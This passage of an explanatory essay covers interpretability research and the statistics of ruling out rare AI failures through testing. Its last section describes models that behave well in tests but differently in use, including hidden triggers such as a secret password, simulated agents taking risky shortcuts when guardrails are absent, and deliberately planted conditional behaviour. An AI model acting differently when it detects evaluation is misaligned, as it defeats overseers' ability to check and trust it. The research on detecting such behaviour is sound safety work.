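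The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then only into part of the computation. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the model has been explained. It does show that the successes weren't a fluke, though most attempts fell short. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that, in the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models.

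### Models that are built to be readable

OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model itself simpler. They forced most of its weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest versions, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. The circuit that closes a quotation with the right mark came from one of these sparse models. On a set of simple coding tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

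The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models had both simpler circuits and greater capability, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the 49 billion weights that Mistral's Large 4 uses at a time.

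*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activations instead of weights. In each layer, all but the most active neurons output zero. The neurons in the resulting model mostly respond to one recognisable thing each, and they form circuits small enough for people to read. The paper reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the lost performance, but it tested this on research models and only suggests that the approach could scale.

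These results count against Wolfram's claim that developers who restrict training to processes people can follow must give up most of its power. Such restrictions do reduce that power, but the size of the loss has varied a great deal with the kind of restriction. The results tell us less about the models people already use. A readable model that performs a task shows that the task can be done in a readable way, but an ordinary model may do it differently.

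### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Jason Gross and colleagues looked for a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on whether people find an explanation satisfying. In 2024 they trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The task has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can test a network on all of them. This proves that the network is correct on about 99.9% of them, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

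The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Gross and colleagues used this to write a shorter proof, in which they considered combinations of three numbers at a time instead of four and assumed the worst possible effect for the remaining cases. It guaranteed about 95% accuracy. A still shorter proof guaranteed about 83%, and the shortest ones much less.

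Across 102 ways of constructing proofs about a model's accuracy, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model's mechanism. More faithful understanding came with guarantees closer to the true accuracy. This makes the idea that an explanation compresses a model's behaviour testable, because someone who claims to understand a network should be able to prove something about it without checking every input.

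The experiment also showed that a network's weights follow the simple pattern only approximately, and the leftover differences look like noise. A proof has to assume that this noise does as much harm as possible at every step, and these worst cases add up. Even in a network with one layer, they lower the accuracy that can be proved by several percentage points. The problem gets worse in larger networks, and the Alignment Research Center developed heuristic explanations to avoid it.

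### The claim that neurons are already clean

Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the sparse models are all based on the assumption that the neurons of an ordinary model are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, rejects this assumption. Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, earlier helped produce some of the evidence he now disputes.

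The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several concepts is superposition. On this account, a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, in combinations that rarely interfere with each other. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study anything. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

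Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. He blames the apparent mess in InceptionV1's later layers on the model's design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. When he trained a version with later design improvements, but with the same data and size, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition would have led him to expect single neurons that responded to unrelated concepts.

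He attributes most of the remaining confusion in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these patterns were unrelated.

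A neuron in a modern language model can output a positive or negative value, and each sign, or "pole", can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of the neurons in a different model interpretable, by its most generous measure.

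He describes the new figures as preliminary and warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how far researchers look into weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. His tools also wrongly listed "unrelated" jobs for the same neuron because they analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often signals that the word "boat" comes next.

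Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

Other researchers were much less impressed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked out the clock-arithmetic network, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of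 neurons matter was still an open question.

### What Goodfire measured

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

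They also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Replacing a neuron with token-by-token predictions of its strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a description that was merely plausible.

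This is much better evidence than the essay's estimate, but the two main figures should be read carefully. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average. If a model's loss is 2 bits per token, the rise is 0.058 bits. Every prediction could have become slightly worse, or the model might have given the right token a fifty-sixth of its former probability in one case out of a hundred and been unaffected in the rest. The second possibility would matter to anyone worried about rare failures.

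The 95% figure depends on the comparison with random text, which is usually easy to distinguish from text on a specific topic such as Colorado. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the predicting model is right about 95% of the time, both for passages that make the neuron fire and for those that don't. The model would flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, but the neuron would fire strongly on only about one of them. A description can therefore pass this test and still be too vague to predict when the neuron will be active in ordinary use.

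Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons serve several unrelated functions. In a separate study of another model, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this causes less trouble than researchers had feared. They examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns either the writer of the fourth Gospel or a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The automatic description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

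### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Goodfire's sparsity results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models from several developers. It measured how many of each model's neurons had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

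| Family | Size range (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token. A person reading one neuron's description every second would need more than three days to get through them. Software could do the reading, and a full explanation could be shorter because many of the neurons probably do similar work. Still, the count shows that a model can use a smaller percentage of its neurons while using more of them for each prediction.

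The group also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. The lower figure omits the neurons in an always-on expert, which Goodfire had not touched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. A neuron that receives only computer code will seem to specialise in code. The group hasn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is. It also hasn't tested the 90% estimate, which is about what neurons do, not how many a model needs.

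### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, while Hilton's 0.01% is a share of everything that goes on inside a model. There is no agreed way to calculate the second share, so Hilton's figure is best read as a rough judgment. But that share could be very low even if nearly every neuron had a label, because most of what a network does depends on how its parts act together.

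In the clock-arithmetic network, for example, about 85% of the 512 neurons respond mostly to a single frequency, so they are clean by Cammarata's standard. Someone could label each one with its frequency, such as "frequency 14" or "frequency 52", and still not know that the network adds numbers, because the explanation lies in the trigonometry that connects the neurons.

Large models have far more possible connections to explain. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons. A list of short descriptions for all of them would be long but manageable. But the model also has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, and in each pair the earlier neuron might influence the later one. That influence can depend on the prompt and on the activity of other neurons. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but researchers still have to find out which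 ones do.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) shows how much can remain unknown after researchers find the relevant neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" dropped to 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 91%. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are needed, whether their effects simply add up, or whether removing some other group would have had the same effect.

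The study examined these questions in smaller models by testing every subset of 12 neurons. Replacing the activations of a few neurons was usually enough to change the answer. In many cases, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common would change it. Both subsets could then be correctly described as producing the answer, so someone who had found only one might wrongly believe the explanation was complete.

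Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Their result supports Cammarata's optimism about labels, but also Potts's point that labels don't solve the harder problems. Finding a neuron that responds to deception would help a developer learn whether a model has a hidden objective. But the developer would also need to know what else makes the neuron fire, since a novel about fraud might activate it too, and how its firing affects what the model does.

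### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks is prone to mistaking chance results for real findings. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed the same weakness in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of the fish's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by chance.

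One way to test a method for explaining models is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has no competence to explain. Méloux and colleagues searched a randomised version of the language model BERT for signs that it could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They found activations that correlated with the difference, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. The two kinds of review contain different words, which was enough to produce different activations even though the network had learned nothing about opinions.

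Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the false correlations, but other problems are harder to correct. Méloux and colleagues review earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable features from randomised networks. Some methods that intervene in a network have also produced explanations of random networks. Researchers who could check every possibility in small networks found many incompatible explanations that fitted equally well.

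The last problem would remain even with perfect statistics. If a network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce an answer, as the "Scar" study suggests, an experiment may be unable to single out one of them as the explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend using more targeted interventions and comparing every result with the same analysis of a randomised network. For classifiers trained on activations, that comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects.

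The warning applies to some explanations more than others. Nanda and colleagues' analysis predicted the trained network's answers to unseen pairs, which no analysis could do for a random network, because a random network can't do clock arithmetic. The warning applies more to neuron labels, since an AI agent asked to describe 20 passages will nearly always find something they share. Tigges and colleagues included a comparison with random directions inside their model. This is a useful check, but it can't replace a test on an untrained model, because a random direction in a trained model still reflects what the model has learned.

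### How to tell "not yet" from "cannot"

One good explanation of a competence refutes the claim that it can't be explained. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the method may be at fault. For three years, researchers could have cited the 1.7% figure as evidence that neurons in language models can't be understood. If Cammarata is even roughly right, much of the failure to explain those neurons was due to poor tools.

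The comparison between 1.7% and 90% would be more convincing if someone tested old and new tools on the same model by the same standard. A steady fall in the unexplained share would suggest that better methods could explain the rest. If autoencoders, neuron descriptions and circuit tracing all failed to explain the same behaviours, however much effort went into them, that would be some evidence of a real limit. The errors that larger autoencoders share with smaller ones don't show such a limit, because they come from a single method.

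Building on Gross and colleagues' approach, researchers could fix how accurate an explanation has to be and measure how its length grows as it covers more inputs. The length should level off if the competence relies on a general method, as it does for addition on a clock, but keep growing in proportion to the number of cases if the competence is made up of unrelated exceptions. Explanations may also get longer as models get larger, judging by the neuron counts from inneratom-ai, but larger models do more, and nobody knows how much of the increase is repetition.

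Researchers would have to try such a test on networks where they know the answer before they could trust it, such as a network trained to memorise random data, which has no short explanation, and the clock-arithmetic network, which has one. A method that gives the same result for both can't show which kind a language model is. Even a method that distinguishes them could only give evidence that a limit exists. Proving a limit would require a theorem about the particular network or task, such as a proof that recovering the explanation would mean breaking a secure cipher.

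People who say "not yet" also need to say what evidence would show they are wrong. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than someone could by just reading the prompt. The suggested cases include patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random gibberish, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts written to get around its safety training. Goodfire's descriptions could fail on these even if they work well on ordinary text. Researchers could write down their predictions for such prompts before running the model, then count how many come true.

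## How rare a failure testing can rule out

Nobody can yet explain a large model well enough to calculate how often it will fail, so developers have to estimate the failure rate from tests. There is a limit to how rare a failure tests can rule out. Real tests may differ from real use, but the limit would remain even if developers tested the model on a random sample of the prompts people will give it, recognised every failure, and never changed the model afterwards.

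### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would give a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has a suspected side effect.

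| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect record. The 95% is not the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people knew about the system before testing.

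If one test fails, the number of tests needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, for self-driving cars, that assessors who doubt their tests are independent can eventually become almost certain of a bound on the failure rate if a few tests fail, whereas a perfect record might only mean that every test was checking the same thing.

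### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Airliners must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to confirm a similar standard by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

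Even when a program improves quickly as engineers fix its faults, testing it until it is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults causing frequent failures tend to show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

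Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder for every team. A developer who uses several AI models to check one another faces the same problem, and can't show with a feasible amount of testing that the models' failures are independent enough.

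These figures apply to systems that testers have to run in real time. Butler and Finelli noted that testing could work for a system that receives an input only once a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Confirming their standard would then take about 16 days. Language models are closer to this case, because many copies can answer test prompts at once. At one cent per test, three billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford.

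Someone would still have to judge three billion answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that once faster computers make huge numbers of tests feasible, the limit becomes how far people can trust the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each test passed. If an automated judge misses half of all failures, *n* tests with no reported failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people have to review about 300,000 false alarms.

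### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. The table gives the results at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row is also enough to give a fleet that is actually 20% safer an 80% chance of passing the test.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
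|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. It could cover 1.6 million miles in a month. Testing can therefore determine whether a car crashes too often much sooner than whether it causes too many deaths.

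*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This inaccuracy makes little difference here. The 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution, and a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still cause about 99 deaths in 11 billion miles, which is enough for the approximation to work well.

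### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything people knew before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They calculated that this person should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). That gives even odds of another run of the same length, but only a 9% chance of a run ten times as long. Anyone who is confident of the longer run must be relying on other evidence.

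Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with test results, but the usual method requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify all those probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them when tests show few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate meets some target. The method considers every set of prior beliefs that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one.

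Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding bound *p*. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below *p* should be at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The next table applies this formula to a bound of one in a million and a target of one in 100 million.

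| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |

Someone who starts with even odds needs about as many tests as the rule of three requires. A confident assessor can manage with a quarter of that number, and a sceptic needs more. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible.

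The prior confidence has to come from something other than the tests, or the assessor will count the same evidence twice. Three million clean tests would raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to about 95%. If the assessor then started from 95% and entered the same tests again, the formula would give 99.7% without any new evidence.

Aircraft engineers get their prior confidence in a system by examining how it is designed and built. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect *n* hours without a failure to be followed by another 10*n*. That expectation comes mostly from the prior. A system with a 95% chance of having no faults has at least a 95% chance of running for any length of time without failing, even if nobody tests it. In the worst case, *n* hours of testing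 without a failure raise the chance of another 10*n* only to about 96%.

This source of confidence is mostly missing for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI systems well enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simpler parts that engineers can verify, such as a separate system that brings a car to a safe stop. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that critical systems need failure rates of around one per 100 million hours, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

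A developer's record with earlier models could also help. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which someone who has seen a method succeed ten times out of ten, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of another success at 11/12, or about 92%. But this assumes the next model is as likely to succeed as its predecessors, which is doubtful if the new model is much more capable. The developer would also need to know that the earlier models had met the target.

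### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. A tester who asks once will probably record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability *q* that each test prompt produces a bad answer. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and plot −ln(−ln *q*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The points tend to lie near a straight line, which they extend to predict the highest *q* in a much larger set of prompts.

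Researchers used 900 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from 90,000 such requests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Under the rule of three, 900 tests without a failure would only bound the failure rate at 1 in 300. In a wider range of tests that forecast the risk from the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error.

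The method relies on the worst prompts in use following the same pattern as the worst prompts in the tests. It would miss a model that misbehaves only when given a secret password, because no other prompt would come close to triggering the failure. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a day with a billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

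Measuring such small probabilities takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

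Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

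The correction works well only if the altered model readily produces the same harmful answers as the original. It also requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's activations, so an outside tester who sees only the answers can't use it. An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for another, since harmless-looking changes in wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

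### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for prompts that make a model fail, by hand or with another AI model. This can find failures that random tests would almost never hit. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or miss a common one because the testers looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon.

A search that finds nothing therefore gives no figure like 3/*n*. It is reassuring only if it would probably have found any serious failure that existed, and nobody has a general way to measure that probability. Forecasts can still help testers decide where to direct their effort. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheaper model that could try many prompts and a better one that could try fewer. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference in results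 was large. Always picking the model that won more often would have been correct 54% of the time overall.

### Learning from use after release

A model used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days. If monitors could recognise every failure and saw none in that time, the rule of three would support a failure rate below one in a billion. But users would have borne the risk, and in practice many failures go unnoticed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients.

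Developers can limit the early risk by releasing a system gradually. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier from strong prior confidence, engineers need only 10,000 hours of testing before release, and the first year's record then supports a larger release the next year. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar plans for self-driving cars, and methods for reusing some of the evidence when the software changes.

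The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised staged release when it rests only on tests and experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that staged release needs justified prior confidence, and that early users face more risk than later ones. They think this is acceptable if the early risk is tolerable, which AI developers would have to show.

Monitoring also helps developers fix the faults they find. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that tests can't show that aircraft software is safe enough. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that, in a statistical model by Bishop, finding and repairing faults greatly improves a fleet's safety in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. This strategy works only if the first failures are survivable. Developers would have no time to repair a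 fault that led thousands of copies of an AI model to do the same irreversible harm on the same day.

### Where a test record is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a risk to human existence might call for a failure rate of one in a trillion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three trillion uses without a failure, or more than eight years at a billion uses a day. A single failure during that time could be the catastrophe the testing was meant to rule out.

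Tests are much better at measuring average performance than at ruling out rare failures. With 10,000 random prompts, developers can estimate a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. Tests are also good at ruling out frequent failures. If a model handles 300 random prompts without failing, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

This can be enough evidence when the alternative is also unreliable. For example, Littlewood and Strigini note that surgical robots could reduce the risk to patients without being extremely reliable, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. Engineers can also avoid depending on a very low failure rate. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. This encouraged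 the use of separate backup systems.

A test record is most useful when the worst possible failure does little harm and is easy to undo. Suppose a shop's chatbot can approve refunds of up to $10. If it passes 3,000 random tests, the shop can be 95% confident that wrongful refunds will cost no more than a cent per conversation on average. If they turn out to cost more, the shop can switch the chatbot off.

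## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

The rule of three works only if developers test a model on a random sample of the prompts it will get in use. They can't draw such a sample before release, because they have to guess what people will ask. If a model does harm only under a condition that is rare in tests but common in use, a long clean test record could lead developers to badly underestimate how often it will do harm after release.

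### Conditions that tests seldom include

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how easily tests can miss such a condition. For example, a self-driving car might rarely be tested in snow, but its owner might live where nearly every trip is snowy. Or developers might test a chatbot mostly on polite prompts, and some customers might then use abusive language with it.

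If a share *r* of test prompts meets the condition, the probability that *m* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*m*, the formula behind the rule of three. This probability depends almost entirely on *m* × *r*, the expected number of tests that meet the condition. The table shows what happens when *r* is one in 100,000.

| Tests | Expected encounters with the condition | Chance that every test misses it |
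|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 million | 10 | less than 0.01% |

A developer who runs 10,000 tests will therefore miss the condition nine times out of ten. If the model always does harm when the condition is met, and half the prompts in use meet it, the model will fail on half of those prompts after passing every test. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, which is correct only for prompts like those in the tests.

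Srivastava also proves that no method of analysing the results can get round this. Let *u* be the share of prompts in use that meet the condition, and *L* the extra harm the model does when they meet it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the risk in use, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(*uL*/4)(1 − *r*)^*m*

In the example, this comes to 11 percentage points, because a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same clean record 90% of the time. Assessors who see that record could guess a failure rate of 25%, halfway between the possible rates of 0% and 50%, but they would be 25 points off either way.

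Testers can also search for the condition by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. This doesn't help if the prompts that meet the condition follow no pattern, because each new prompt then has the same small chance of meeting it. A search of 10,000 prompts would succeed at most 10% of the time. But such a condition is, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so the harm is rare too. For the condition to be common in use but impossible to find in tests, Srivastava has to assume that whoever controls the deployment holds a cryptographic secret that the testers lack. Most conditions that matter in practice are, like snow, easy to test for once somebody thinks of them.

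### One test record, different aims

If tests include a condition even occasionally, running enough of them will eventually reveal how the model behaves under it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers what happens when tests never include the condition. The argument uses the statistical idea of identifiability. A hidden quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. For example, weighing two sealed boxes together doesn't identify the weight of each, because a total of 10 kilograms could be 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. Weighing them together again wouldn't show which is right.

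A model's aims can be hidden in the same way, as Seth and Sankarapu argued. If one possible model is always honest, and another is honest in every conversation the tests could contain but dishonest in some others, no test record can change the odds between them. Someone who thought the first model 99 times as likely before testing should still think so after a million tests. The tests do rule out models that misbehave openly, but the remaining models have different aims and the same record.

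Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to get past lava. Guardrails were always visible in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided the lava in either case, while the other took risky shortcuts where guardrails were missing. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the two agents failed at similar rates in tests (0.009% for the careful one and 0.008% for the other), but in use the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. An agent might behave like the second one because it is hiding something, or because it never learned to cope without guardrails. The theorem covers both cases, and we can't tell from the test results which one applies.

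A model can act differently in tests and in use only if something in its input differs between them. Santos-Grueiro shows that if the input carries *I* bits of information about whether it comes from a test, the rate at which the model does any particular thing can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). A hundredth of a bit allows a difference of up to 14 percentage points. To lower this limit to one in a million, testers would have to reduce the information to about half a trillionth of a bit. Making tests more realistic therefore protects much better against large differences in behaviour than against rare disasters.

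### Whether ordinary training produces such models

The identifiability theorem assumes that two possible models behave the same on every test and differ elsewhere, and this assumption already contains most of its conclusion. Any finite evidence is consistent with more than one possibility. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points on a graph, but people still extrapolate successfully because they have reason to think some curves are more likely than others. The theorem shows that a test record can't establish a model's aims without a similar reason to think some possible models are more likely than others. It doesn't estimate how many real models have hidden conditions. Srivastava says that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have them, and Santos-Grueiro says that good behaviour in tests doesn't imply deception.

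Ordinary training might be unlikely to produce behaviour that changes under a hidden condition, because one way of behaving is simpler than two and a switch between them. Researchers have planted such behaviour in models on purpose, and Santos-Grueiro did so with about 1,500 training examples. These experiments show that a model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training would make it do so.

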